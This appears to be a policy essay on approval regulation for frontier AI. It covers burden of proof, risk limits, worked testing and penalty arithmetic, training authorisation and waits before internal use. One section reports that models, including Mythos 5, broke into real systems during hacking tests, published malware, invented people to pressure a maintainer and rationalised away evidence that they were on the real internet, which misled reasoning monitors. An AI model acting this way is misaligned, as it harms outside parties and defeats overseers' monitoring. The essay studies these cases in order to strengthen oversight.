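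The regulator should answer the reviewers claim by claim. If it approves a model despite an "unsupported" mark, it should name the evidence that fills the gap. Large benefits don't disprove a finding that monitoring fails. They may be a reason to accept the failure, but the regulator should then say that it is accepting it. A mark of "impossible to judge" should count heavily against a developer that withheld access. If no good test exists yet, the regulator should consider whether limiting the model to a narrower use would make the question less important.

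### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose 30 people with no laboratory training try to plan the production of a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. Six of the 15 who use Model A succeed, compared with three of the 15 who use only a search engine. Chance could easily produce that gap, so Model A might give no help or a lot.

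This trial can't show either that the model is dangerous or that it is acceptably safe. The model therefore goes on sale if the regulator has to show danger, but is held back if the developer has to show acceptable safety.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much evidence is produced. A trial with about 80 people in each group would usually detect a difference between rates of 20% and 40%. A developer has a reason to pay for that trial if it bears the burden, but otherwise it may be better off leaving the question open.

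The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence has to be. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. That standard is far too low for frontier models, since it would allow the release of a model with a 49% chance of inadequate safeguards. Regulators can't require certainty either, because no evidence could provide it. The standard should rise with the possible harm and with the difficulty of undoing the decision. A developer that wants to publish a model's weights should need much stronger evidence than one offering the same model to a thousand vetted firms for three months.

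A developer shouldn't have to disprove every disaster that a reviewer can imagine. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) warns that a horrific imagined outcome doesn't by itself justify the most restrictive response. A fair rule would make the objector set out plausible steps from the model to the harm. The developer would then have to show that its safeguards reliably block at least one of those steps.

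After approval, part of the burden of proof should move to the regulator. Before suspending Model A, the regulator should have to produce new evidence against a claim in the safety case, and the developer would then have to re-establish that claim. The regulator should also have to prove a breach before imposing a fine. Anthropic's October draft goes much further and would require the government to prove its case to a court before stopping any model.

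### Fixed limits or a balance of risk and benefit

Under American aviation guidance, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours, however useful the aircraft is. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those limits, operators have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing more would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

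Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that limits like these would help with AI because companies have strong incentives to decide afterwards that whatever risk they found is acceptable. Weighing risk against benefit case by case, as the FRONTIER Act would, makes that easier. It also lets a regulator accept a little more risk from a very useful model, which seems reasonable up to a point.

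Regulators can't set the limit just by copying a number from another industry. Koessler and colleagues report acceptable yearly probabilities ranging from one in a million to one in 100 billion for accidents that kill 1,000 people. Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents. Under the Dutch nuclear rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely.

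A limit must also specify which risks it covers. American rocket launches once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three hazards, and now have a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. If an AI developer could split cyber misuse into ten scenarios and meet the limit for each one separately, the total risk could be ten times the limit.

Regulators will often want to measure how much risk a model adds to what already exists. If each developer uses its competitors' models as the baseline, every addition can look small. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. A baseline from a fixed date would stop total risk from rising gradually with every release.

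The main objection to fixed risk limits is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds, which evaluators can test more reliably. A strict limit also gives developers an incentive to produce low estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that no single person can easily skew the overall estimate.

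Company practice was still uneven two years later. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that some developers treat a threshold as a reason to stop, while others treat it as a reason to add safeguards. The EU's code requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements in the model and users getting round safeguards, but developers often leave it out.

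Ziosi and colleagues also found no agreed way to add up different kinds of risk, or to decide whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. One unacceptable risk should be enough if it is catastrophic. Being unusually good at resisting fraud doesn't make up for helping someone spread a virus, even though some industries let an operator offset a higher risk in one place with a reduction elsewhere.

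The British approach is probably the best one to adapt. The regulator would set a limit on risk in advance, taking the general benefits of AI into account. It would not approve a model above that limit, even if the developer promised a cure for cancer. For models below the limit, the regulator would weigh the remaining risk against the benefits and the cost of further safeguards.

### Carpenter and Ezell on approval under uncertainty

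A regulator can approve a dangerous model or delay a safe one. With the same evidence, a stricter rule makes the first error less common and the second more common. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety where the harm would be greater and harder to reverse. This usually favours delay, since a developer can release a safe model a month late but can't take back published weights. But delay can also do permanent harm, for instance if patients die waiting for a treatment the model would have helped to find.

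The law's definition of a frontier model also affects these errors. Carpenter (2024) points out in a preliminary paper, *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, that a very broad definition spreads officials' attention over so many models that they miss dangers.

Only better evidence can reduce both errors, and Carpenter and Ezell explain why approval regulation tends to produce more of it. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company left to itself stops testing once it is satisfied. The regulator is normally harder to satisfy, so the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Most of the cost of drug approval comes from this testing rather than from the agency's decision.

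Drug companies also earn the most from their newest products, so even a rich company wants to keep the regulator's trust for when it next applies for approval. AI developers are probably in a similar position, because customers move quickly to newer models.

Carpenter and Ezell still doubt that the drug system would fit frontier AI. Researchers can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because a drug's molecule stays the same, but a model can change whenever someone trains it further or connects it to new software, so results for one version may not hold for the next. Drug regulators also mostly know what to look for, such as liver damage, which has standard measurements and well-known consequences. Some of AI's dangers may have no known probability, and there may be others that nobody has imagined. Similarly, the stress tests that banks went through before the 2008 financial crisis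 didn't include a bad enough fall in house prices.

Breaking the rules is also easier to hide with AI than with drugs. Drug trials need patients, clinics and a registered molecule, and insurers generally won't pay for unapproved drugs. An AI developer can test or use a model without anyone outside the company knowing. Storing a rejected model is riskier than storing a failed drug, because a thief can run the model. Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules.

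Some of these objections have good replies. Carpenter and Ezell note that the United States began regulating drugs in 1906 without a general veto, and that testing methods and the law then developed together over decades. Europe later moved towards the stricter American standards, contrary to the usual fear of a race to the bottom. Carpenter and Ezell accept that learning gradually is a seriously flawed approach for AI, because the worst harms may be hard to recover from.

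*Certified Safe* grades the obstacles to regulatory approval as "shallow" or "deep". Secret training runs are a shallow problem, since few data centres can train a frontier model and the spending is hard to hide. The deep problems include the lack of safety requirements and tests, and the difficulty of catching developers that secretly use or release a model. The grading dates from 2024, but the deep problems still seem hard to solve.

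*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* expects an AI scheme to be more flexible than earlier approval systems. It might be, but only if legislators write that flexibility into the law.

The most convincing reply, in a footnote to Carpenter's paper, is that the lack of agreed ways to measure catastrophic risk is just as much a problem for self-regulation. Without an approval system, the developer has to make the decision under the same uncertainty.

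### When more tests are worth the delay

Suppose the regulator could approve Model A today or order four more weeks of safeguard tests. In this invented example, releasing the model with inadequate safeguards would cause $50 billion of harm on average. The delay would cost $800 million. The tests would catch 60% of inadequate safeguards, and the developer would then fix them before release. If *p* is the probability that the safeguards are inadequate, the tests prevent an average harm of

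*p* × 0.6 × $50 billion = *p* × $30 billion.

The tests are worth the delay when this is more than $800 million, which happens when *p* is above 0.8 ÷ 30, or about 2.7%. The regulator can therefore be right to order the tests even if it thinks Model A is very probably safe.

| What changes | Testing pays if the chance of inadequate safeguards is above |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.7% |
| Delay costs $400 million | 1.3% |
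| Delay costs $1.6 billion | 5.3% |
| Tests catch 30% of bad cases | 5.3% |
| Tests catch 90% of bad cases | 1.8% |
| Harm is $5 billion | 27% |
| Harm is $500 billion | 0.27% |

False alarms have little effect on the break-even point. If the tests also wrongly failed one in ten adequate models, and each mistake cost another $800 million, it would rise only to about 2.9%.

The same arithmetic helps the regulator decide when to stop testing. If the chance of inadequate safeguards was 5% and Model A passes, the chance falls to about 2.1%, because the tests would have missed 40% of bad cases. That is below 2.7%, so another round at the same price wouldn't be worth it. If the chance was 10%, it falls to 4.3%, and another round would be worthwhile if the new tests could find flaws that the old ones missed. (Simply repeating the old tests probably wouldn't.)

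The regulator can check the delay figure fairly well against the developer's sales forecasts. The figure may be too high, because the developer has a reason to exaggerate and some customers will buy four weeks later anyway. It may also be too low, because the public may lose benefits that never appear in the developer's revenue. It seems plausible that the figure is wrong by a factor of two or three, but not by a factor of 100.

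The regulator can also estimate the detection rate by giving testers copies of the model with deliberately weakened safeguards and counting how many they identify. Real flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, so the regulator should treat the result as an upper estimate.

The harm figure has no comparable check. Carpenter uses a standard insurance model, in which expected harm is the expected number of incidents multiplied by their average cost. Insurers can estimate both for hurricanes from long records. Nobody has a record of catastrophes caused by frontier models, and the average cost depends heavily on the rarest and worst cases.

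The $50 billion in average harm might come from a 99% chance of $1 billion in fraud and a 1% chance of a $4.9 trillion disaster. If the chance of the disaster is instead 0.1%, the average harm falls to about $6 billion and the break-even point rises from 2.7% to about 23%. No evidence available today could reliably distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance. Ziosi and colleagues warn that numerical scores can hide this kind of uncertainty.

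A regulator should therefore run the calculation across the range of harm it considers plausible. If that range is $5 billion to $500 billion, a 30% chance of inadequate safeguards justifies the tests even at the low end, and a 0.1% chance doesn't justify them even at the high end. Most real cases will fall between these two, and in those the developer should run the tests because it bears the burden of proof.

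### Types of conditions

Even after passing the tests, Model A has a 2.1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, an expected loss of about $1 billion. The regulator can try to lower this loss with conditions. The table lists six types of condition, with invented examples and ways a developer might get round each one.

| Type | Condition on Model A | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Only vetted security firms may use the less restricted version | The developer sells it through a reseller that doesn't check |
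| Functions | Public users may not run code through Model A | A partner company connects the model to its own code-running tool |
| Monitoring | Monitoring must stop 90% of an outsider's hidden attacks each month | The developer tunes it to last month's attacks |
| Security | No employee can copy the weights alone | A forgotten backup has weaker protection |
| Expiry date | The approval ends after 12 months | The developer moves users to a near-identical "new" model |
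| Further tests | An outside team tests the safeguards in 20 more languages within three months | The developer delays giving access |

These types aren't equally reliable. Ziosi and colleagues describe a ranking from product-safety standards that puts safe design first, protective devices second and warnings to users last. By this ranking, not connecting Model A to a code-running tool is better than connecting it and training it to refuse bad requests, and a warning in the terms of service is worse than either. Refusals deserve particular suspicion because a public competition that Ziosi and colleagues cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies.

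The language tests are included because, as the same paper describes, models tend to be less safe in languages with little training text. A regulator should postpone a test until after release only if it could tolerate a bad result while the model is already in use. When drug companies promise to do studies after approval, they often finish them late or not at all.

*Certified Safe* would add emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring and security rules for every site that holds the model. It would also forbid every use that the approval doesn't list. This is better than listing prohibited uses, because the developer has to get approval before trying something that nobody had thought of.

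Renewing approval every year or so seems worth the paperwork for a powerful model that stays on sale. Salvador thinks the frontier moves so quickly that approvals don't need regular renewal, but an old model can become more dangerous as people build better tools around it. An expiry date also puts the burden of proof back on the developer, whereas a regulator has to find new evidence before it can suspend an approval.

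### What makes a condition enforceable

A good condition needs the same parts as the commitments in the application, including a measure and an automatic consequence. An inspector must also be able to check the condition without relying on the developer's word. The ban on running code is easy to check because anyone with a public account can try to make the model run code.

The developer must be able to comply with each condition. Even a careful company would eventually break the condition "No criminal may use Model A", because compliance depends on what criminals do. The regulator could instead require the company to close an account within an hour of detecting an attack, which the company's own staff and software can do.

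The condition should also cover resellers, partners and slightly altered versions of the model. Before attaching it, the regulator could ask a reviewer to spend a day looking for ways around it. The reviewer would quickly find most of the loopholes in the table.

Some breaches are very hard to detect from outside. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving, and misled regulators until an employee defied instructions and told them in August 2015. An AI developer could similarly get one model approved and then run another. *Certified Safe* counts this among the deep problems. The regulator could keep a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and compare it with the files on the developer's servers during unannounced inspections. This would catch a simple swap, but not a hidden copy in another data centre.

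### Setting penalties so that breach doesn't pay

Suppose Model A's developer could earn an extra $300 million by secretly letting public users run code, with a 25% chance of getting caught (both figures are invented). A fine equal to the gain would cost it only $75 million on average, so breaking the condition would pay very well. To remove the profit, the fine has to exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection:

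$300 million ÷ 0.25 = $1.2 billion.

The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be less than the required $1.2 billion for any company with a turnover below $40 billion. Better detection reduces the fine needed. If violators had an 80% chance of getting caught, $375 million would be enough, so spending more on inspectors may deter more violations than raising the maximum fine.

A developer that finds its own breach should pay less if it reports the breach than if it hides it. In the same example, a developer that reports might have to give up the $300 million it gained from the breach and pay another $30 million, while one that hides the breach would pay $1.6 billion if the regulator discovered it. Hiding the breach would then cost $400 million on average and reporting it would cost $330 million, both more than the developer gained.

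These penalties should apply even if the breach harms nobody, because the developer may just have been lucky.

Suspension is often a better threat than a fine. Six weeks off the market would cost Model A's developer $1.2 billion, at the $200 million a week implied by the earlier figures. The regulator could also review the company's next model more slowly and thoroughly, using the incentive Carpenter and Ezell describe.

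Regulators also need smaller penalties. If the only punishment for a late report is to shut down a product with millions of users, officials will hesitate to impose it, and companies will notice their hesitation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index that compares countries' capacity to control AI, sensibly counts records of intervention as well as legal powers.

All of this assumes that the company expects to need the regulator's goodwill later. *Certified Safe* warns that the temptation to evade the rules may grow as developers get closer to immensely valuable AI. A company that believes its next model will put it permanently ahead of everyone else might accept almost any fine. To stop such a company, the regulator would need to be able to cut off the model's computing power before the breach succeeds.

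## Deciding whether training may start and continue

A frontier model can do serious damage before its release, unlike Elixir Sulfanilamide, which hurt nobody until it left the factory. Thieves can copy the model, it can attack outside computers while engineers are testing it, and employees can give it access to the company's most sensitive systems. An approval system that begins at release comes too late to prevent these harms.

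### Theft and accidents during testing

A model becomes worth stealing well before it is finished, and good security takes months to build, so a developer has to start work on security before training. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, the level needed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees.

Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026). That is good news, but it also means that Anthropic trained earlier models while many of those issues existed. The company has now postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, partly to protect the weights better (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed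 limit*, 2026).

Testing how well a model can hack is risky because engineers have to switch off some safeguards and let it attack something. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during such tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as allowed by the test.

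One of these incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. A regulator should therefore ask for the raw records of an incident as well as the developer's first explanation.

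The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July, except that it had deliberately given the models internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic three days after the behaviour began and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

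(Mythos 5 was already on the market by July, but developers and outside testers run the same kind of exercise on unreleased models.)

Clearer instructions would help but wouldn't be enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI exercise and found that the model often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either. When Anthropic tried monitors that read this reasoning on records of its own incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors, which watch a run live and can block actions, caught these behaviours reliably.

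Permission to train should include conditions on testing. Internet access should be off unless someone has justified it in writing, a person who didn't build the test should confirm that the isolation works, and a live monitor should be able to cut the connection. Restricting access makes some tests less realistic, and a model that can't download ordinary tools may look weaker than it is. AISI is trying to solve this with network controls that allow some connections and block others, which seems better than choosing between full internet access and none.

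### Salvador's training authorisation

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed proposal for approving training. The developer of a model above the compute threshold would submit a five-part application and could not start training until the regulator had accepted all five parts.

The application first describes the model's design, its training data and where the developer plans to offer it. The developer marks what it considers secret. The application then gives a timetable with the exact amount of compute for each stage. Model A's timetable would list 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for pretraining and 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for reinforcement learning, over 116 days (invented figures, as before).

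The third part contains the forecasts, which the regulator scrutinizes most closely. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints, which they can test like a finished model. The developer predicts the score at each checkpoint, with a range, and explains the prediction with evidence such as results from smaller models. If the regulator finds the reasoning poor, it will probably reject the application.

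The forecasts determine how strict the safety and security parts have to be. The safety measures include tests that need few resources at very frequent checkpoints and a full set of tests at longer intervals, and they must be adequate for a model somewhat more capable than the developer expects. The security part covers the data centres, anywhere else the developer stores the model, and the login details and software that employees use to reach it. The regulator can certify a data centre in advance for models up to a certain level, which saves time on the next application.

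This gives developers a good reason to forecast honestly. A developer that forecasts too high pays for security it doesn't need, and one that forecasts too low risks a pause. It also deters developers from giving a range of 5% to 95% so that they can never be wrong, at least if the regulator requires security that fits the top of the range.

Once training starts, the regulator inspects the sites, checks that the run matches the application, and compares the model's scores with the developer's forecasts. If a score falls outside the forecast range, the developer has to revise its later forecasts. It doesn't have to explain the difference, because often nobody can, but it can regain confidence by making accurate forecasts from then on. If the new forecasts are much higher, the developer has to improve security. The regulator can also force a pause, for example if a model matches the best in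 the world a third of the way through training, or if the revised forecast would have led the regulator to reject the original application.

The developer's testing of its own checkpoints is a weakness, because the developer may be tempted to test leniently or report results favorably. Reviewers should rerun some of the tests without telling the developer in advance which ones.

### Starting with notification

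A new regulator probably couldn't run all this in its first year. Belfield's path to approval therefore starts by only requiring developers to notify the government of a large training run, which is even easier than the risk assessment. Security rules would tighten gradually. *Certified Safe* also accepts that a first law might cover only release and add training when models become more tempting to steal.

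By this measure, the EU is on the first step, since developers must notify the European Commission when a model will pass its threshold. The United States hasn't reached that step. A regulator can start learning from notifications immediately, but the events of 2026 are a good reason not to spend years on each step.

Belfield's separate paper on sharing information is the best guide to what a notification should contain. Besides the dates, compute, data, expected capability and testers, it lists the location and owner of the computing cluster, the security measures, and how the developer will monitor capabilities and risks during the run. Some of this, such as the dates, can be public, but details that would help a thief should go only to the government.

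Notification works only if the regulator can find developers that don't notify. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised reports of how much the chips are in use. One method is to send a coded challenge to chips chosen at random. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is doing. Inspectors could later visit to verify the reports and check the chips for tampering. The regulator would halt any undeclared run and could punish both the developer and the data centre.

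### Model A at a quarter of its compute

Model A reaches its first major checkpoint after 29 days, when it has used 25% of its planned compute. The forecast for its score on a suite of 400 tasks was 30%, plus or minus 6 points. The result is 41%, which is 5 points above the top of the range. (All figures in this example are invented.)

Reviewers should first check the result. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because with 400 tasks the score would normally be within about 5 points of the model's true ability. But some tasks may have leaked into the training data. If 40 had leaked and the model solved all of them, it would have solved only 34% of the other 360, which is inside the forecast range. Reviewers should check for leaks together with the developer, which has a strong interest in finding one.

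If they don't find one, the developer needs a new forecast for the finished model. Its old forecast was 50%, and the regulator had approved its security for scores of up to 60%. A simple way to extend the curve is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the old forecast, the odds rose from 0.43 (a score of 30%) to 1 (a score of 50%), a factor of 2.33. If Model A is ahead of schedule and keeps improving at the expected rate, its odds will rise by the same factor, from 0.69 to about 1.6, which gives a final score of 62%.

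More worryingly, Model A may have started to learn faster, since its score at 12.5% of compute was 24%, close to the forecast of 22%. Its odds had multiplied by 2.2 since the previous checkpoint, while its compute had doubled. If its odds grow at the same rate over the remaining three doublings of compute, the final score will be 77%.

To find out which forecast is right, it would be much safer to pause and test the copies that the developer saved between 12.5% and 25% of compute than to keep training until the next major checkpoint, at 50% of compute. The first forecast predicts 51% at that checkpoint and the second predicts 60%. If the second is right, Model A will already have reached the limit of its approved security by the time anyone knows.

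| Choice | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the score and continue | Reviewers confirm a leak or a faulty test | The developer may search until it finds an excuse |
| Continue with a new forecast | The top of the new range is still within approved security | A second surprise may come before the next test |
| Continue with better security and more frequent tests | The developer can make the improvements within days | Staff may rush the work |
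| Pause | Nobody knows which forecast is right, or security is too weak | Delay and idle chips |
| Shorten the run | A smaller model would still be useful and would stay within the limit | The developer may quietly finish the run later |
| End the authorisation | The developer hid results, or can't make the model secure | The developer loses most of its investment |

The developer can propose any of the first five, but only the regulator should be able to approve a restart after a surprise this large. The pause should be automatic. For Model A, a reasonable plan would be to stop for ten days, test the saved copies, and bring security up to the standard for a 77% model unless the tests rule out that forecast. Training could then continue with a checkpoint after every further 5% of compute.

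If the 100,000 chips cost $2 an hour each and stood idle, the pause would cost $48 million. That is less than a tenth of the cost of running them for the full 116 days, and the developer could use them for other work during the pause. Any staff who have already begun to use the half-trained model should also stop using it during the pause.

A score of 20% would also be outside the range. The model may be less capable than expected, or someone may have run the test badly, so reviewers should investigate before they treat the low score as reassuring.

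### Whether forecasts are good enough

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can predict what a model will be able to do. If that were true, the regulator would be comparing results with guesses, and its decisions to pause training would be close to random.

The evidence is stronger for broad measures of ability. In its GPT-4 technical report (2023), OpenAI describes using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict GPT-4's final error in guessing the next word. David Owen of the research group Epoch AI (2024) tried to predict scores on a well-known collection of hard tasks across a tenfold increase in compute. His predictions were off by an average of 6 percentage points for the whole collection, but 18 points for individual tasks.

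Model A's 25% checkpoint is only a fourfold increase away from the end of training, so a forecast made there for a broad suite of tasks should be fairly good. The first forecast, made before training starts, will often be worse. But regulators worry most about narrow abilities, such as planning the production of a virus, which are much harder to predict than an average across tasks. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the usual methods may not detect an ability that appears suddenly. A developer therefore has to test narrow dangerous abilities directly at every checkpoint and keep a wide safety margin.

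Forecasting has probably also become harder since those studies, which mostly concern pretraining. Reinforcement learning now takes a larger share of compute, and AI is speeding up AI research. The Straits Times reported that METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A developer that extends an old trend may well underestimate progress.

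More seriously, a capability forecast doesn't predict how a model will behave. The 2026 incidents were alarming mainly because models used their hacking skills on the wrong targets. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether it was real. When it later built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Regulators should therefore require behavioural tests at checkpoints too.

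Forecasts are worth keeping even though they sometimes fail. From a failed forecast, the regulator learns that the developer doesn't understand its model as well as it thought, which is useful to know when three quarters of the training is still to come.

### When training never really stops

A training authorisation is easiest to design for a run with a clear beginning and end, but a developer can keep training the same weights for as long as it likes. Suppose Model A's developer finishes the approved run at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then adds 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning every month (invented figures again). Each addition is only half the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but after eight months the total has doubled to 8 × 10²⁶.

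The solution is to count all the compute used to train the weights since the start of pretraining. The European Commission's guidelines do roughly this, treating further training by the same developer as part of the same model's lifecycle. A regulator could then require a new authorisation whenever the total grows by, say, half, which for Model A would happen after four months.

Measuring compute alone would miss a change that takes little compute but makes a big difference. Developers should also need a new authorisation if a checkpoint scores above the approved range, or if they want to train the model for something the application didn't mention, such as running other AI systems. Each authorisation should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year. A developer that splits one model into ten specialised versions should add the shared compute to each version's total. Otherwise, it could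 restart the count by making a copy.

This would still leave some cases unclear. A developer might merge two models, or pretrain a new one largely on text that an old one generated. The regulator can't settle every case in advance, so a developer that is unsure should have to ask, and the regulator should answer within a few days.

### Internal use as a separate decision

Permission to train a model shouldn't include permission to use it for real work inside the company, which can begin before training ends. If the law requires approval only for release, a company could use its strongest model internally for years without approval.

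A model used only inside the company has fewer users, and they are easier to trust than the public, so some risks are smaller. *Certified Safe* suggests, for instance, that a model only for trusted employees may need fewer rules about bias. But the model often has far more power, because employees may let it change the company's code, start experiments on its computers and work overnight without supervision. AISI concluded from its own incident that capable agents with privileged access can cause harm without anyone misusing them. The danger grows when the model is used to build the next one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that if systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control, and securing and monitoring the systems would matter much more.

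The regulator could approve internal use in stages. Model A's developer might first let 50 employees use the model on an isolated network, then let all its engineers use the model to write code that a person checks, and finally let the model run research projects by itself. At each stage, the developer would have to show what the model can access, who can switch it off, and how the company would detect sabotage. For the last stage, the developer should also show that the model can't change the software that monitors it or approve its own changes to training code.

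Companies won't have to wait for an official every time an engineer wants a new tool if the rule covers only models that are clearly more capable than those already approved for the same use, and only new kinds of access. Amodei's November outline would require a risk assessment whenever a company begins internal use of a new frontier model. Anthropic has already delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, so such a delay is possible.

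A company that trains a model without asking permission is much harder to catch. The regulator would need records of how much computing power the model uses and for whom, and on-site evaluators who can talk to staff.

### A wait before a model helps build the next

Amodei proposes a simpler rule for the most worrying kind of internal use. The law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times quotes him as saying this would "prevent it from accelerating out of control". Anthropic adopted a voluntary 14-day wait a few weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the wait applies to any model that advances the frontier, but safety and security work is exempt. Amodei calls the voluntary wait an experiment and says it may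 get longer.

A wait costs the company less time than its length suggests, because researchers carry on with the older model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did, a wait of *w* days delays the next model by

*w* × (1 − 1/*s*) days,

as long as the next model takes longer than *w* days to build.

| Speed of research with the new model | Delay from a 14-day wait | From 60 days | From 90 days |
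|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 2 times as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule is mild while AI gives modest help and gets stricter as the help grows, as a speed limit should. It also limits how often models can build better models. A company could go through 26 generations in a year with a 14-day wait, but only four to six with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

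By the EU code's standard, fourteen days is also too short for a proper outside review. A waiting period alone ends on a fixed date even if someone has found a serious problem. An approval system could use the same 60 to 90 days to test the model, and let the model work on its successor only once the regulator agreed.

The rule depends on what counts as a much stronger model. A company could give its own researchers ten successive models, each too small an improvement to trigger a wait. To prevent this, the regulator should compare each model with the last one that went through a wait, rather than with the one just before it. The exemption for safety work is harder to define. If the new model fixes a security flaw in the training software and also makes training 5% faster, it has arguably done both safety and capabilities research. It would be better to exempt projects on a list agreed in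 advance than to rely on what an engineer says the work is for. During the wait, the new model also shouldn't write training data for its successor or grade the successor's answers.

*Enforcement.* No regulator will stop a researcher inside the company from asking the new model for an idea and typing it up as their own. A regulator can much more easily stop thousands of copies of the model from running experiments day and night, because those experiments leave records and use a lot of computing power. Those copies are also the main reason to want a wait.

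Foreign competition is the hardest objection. Amodei points out that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he estimates, according to Parekh, that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A law would treat American companies equally but wouldn't slow Chinese ones. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 90-day wait sets a company back 30 days per generation, so three generations would use up half of a six-month lead.

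Amodei proposes combining the wait with tighter export controls on chips, which might preserve the lead but would take time to have much effect. Scientific American reported that Anthropic had earlier said a global slowdown would need all the leading companies to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed. The magazine quoted the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Postponing pretraining by at least six weeks is decent evidence against that view. The 14-day wait is much weaker evidence, since it probably delays Anthropic by only about five days.

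A country that tries to protect its lead by skipping the wait can still lose that lead suddenly if someone steals the model. A 60-day wait therefore seems worthwhile if the company uses the time to secure the weights, but much less so if a foreign rival is only a month or two behind.

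## Deciding whether the model may be released

By the time Model A finishes training, its developer has spent more than half a billion dollars on chips and wants to start selling. This is a bad time to start arguing over which tests the model must pass, because the developer would push for tests it expected to do well on, and an official who had already seen some scores could pick tests to get the result they wanted.

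### Agreeing on the requirements during training

*Certified Safe* proposes avoiding this by having the regulator and the developer write two documents during training. The regulator is mainly responsible for the certification basis, which lists the requirements the model has to meet. The developer is mainly responsible for the test plan, which sets out how to show that the model meets each one. By agreeing to the list, the regulator accepts that a model meeting every requirement is ready for the kind of release the developer has described.

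Each requirement should be demonstrable, meaning that a test exists, or soon will, that reliably separates models that meet it from models that don't. It should also be specific, with a number where possible, as in aviation rules. The list should be comprehensive enough that a model can't meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

Achieving all three at once is very hard. The table shows three ways to write a requirement about cyber misuse for Model A.

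| Requirement | Demonstrable | Specific | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A doesn't make serious cyberattacks significantly more likely | No, because nobody can run that experiment | No | Yes, for cyber misuse |
| Model A refuses 99% of 2,000 listed requests for help with an attack | Yes | Yes | No, because attackers can split the work into innocent-looking requests |
| Twenty outside hackers find no repeatable way past the safeguards in four weeks | Mostly, but the result depends on who they are | Fairly | Partly, because it covers whatever they think of trying |

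*Certified Safe* warns that highly specific requirements can miss important dangers while creating an illusion of safety, and suggests that early requirements should lean towards general principles. That makes sense while regulators have little experience, but general principles give officials more room to treat two similar models differently.

A longer list of requirements also makes it more likely that a model will fail by mistake. If a list has 20 requirements and each test independently has a 5% chance of failing a model that meets its requirement, a model that meets all 20 has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The test plan should therefore specify in advance when the developer can repeat a test, and the repeat should use new questions.

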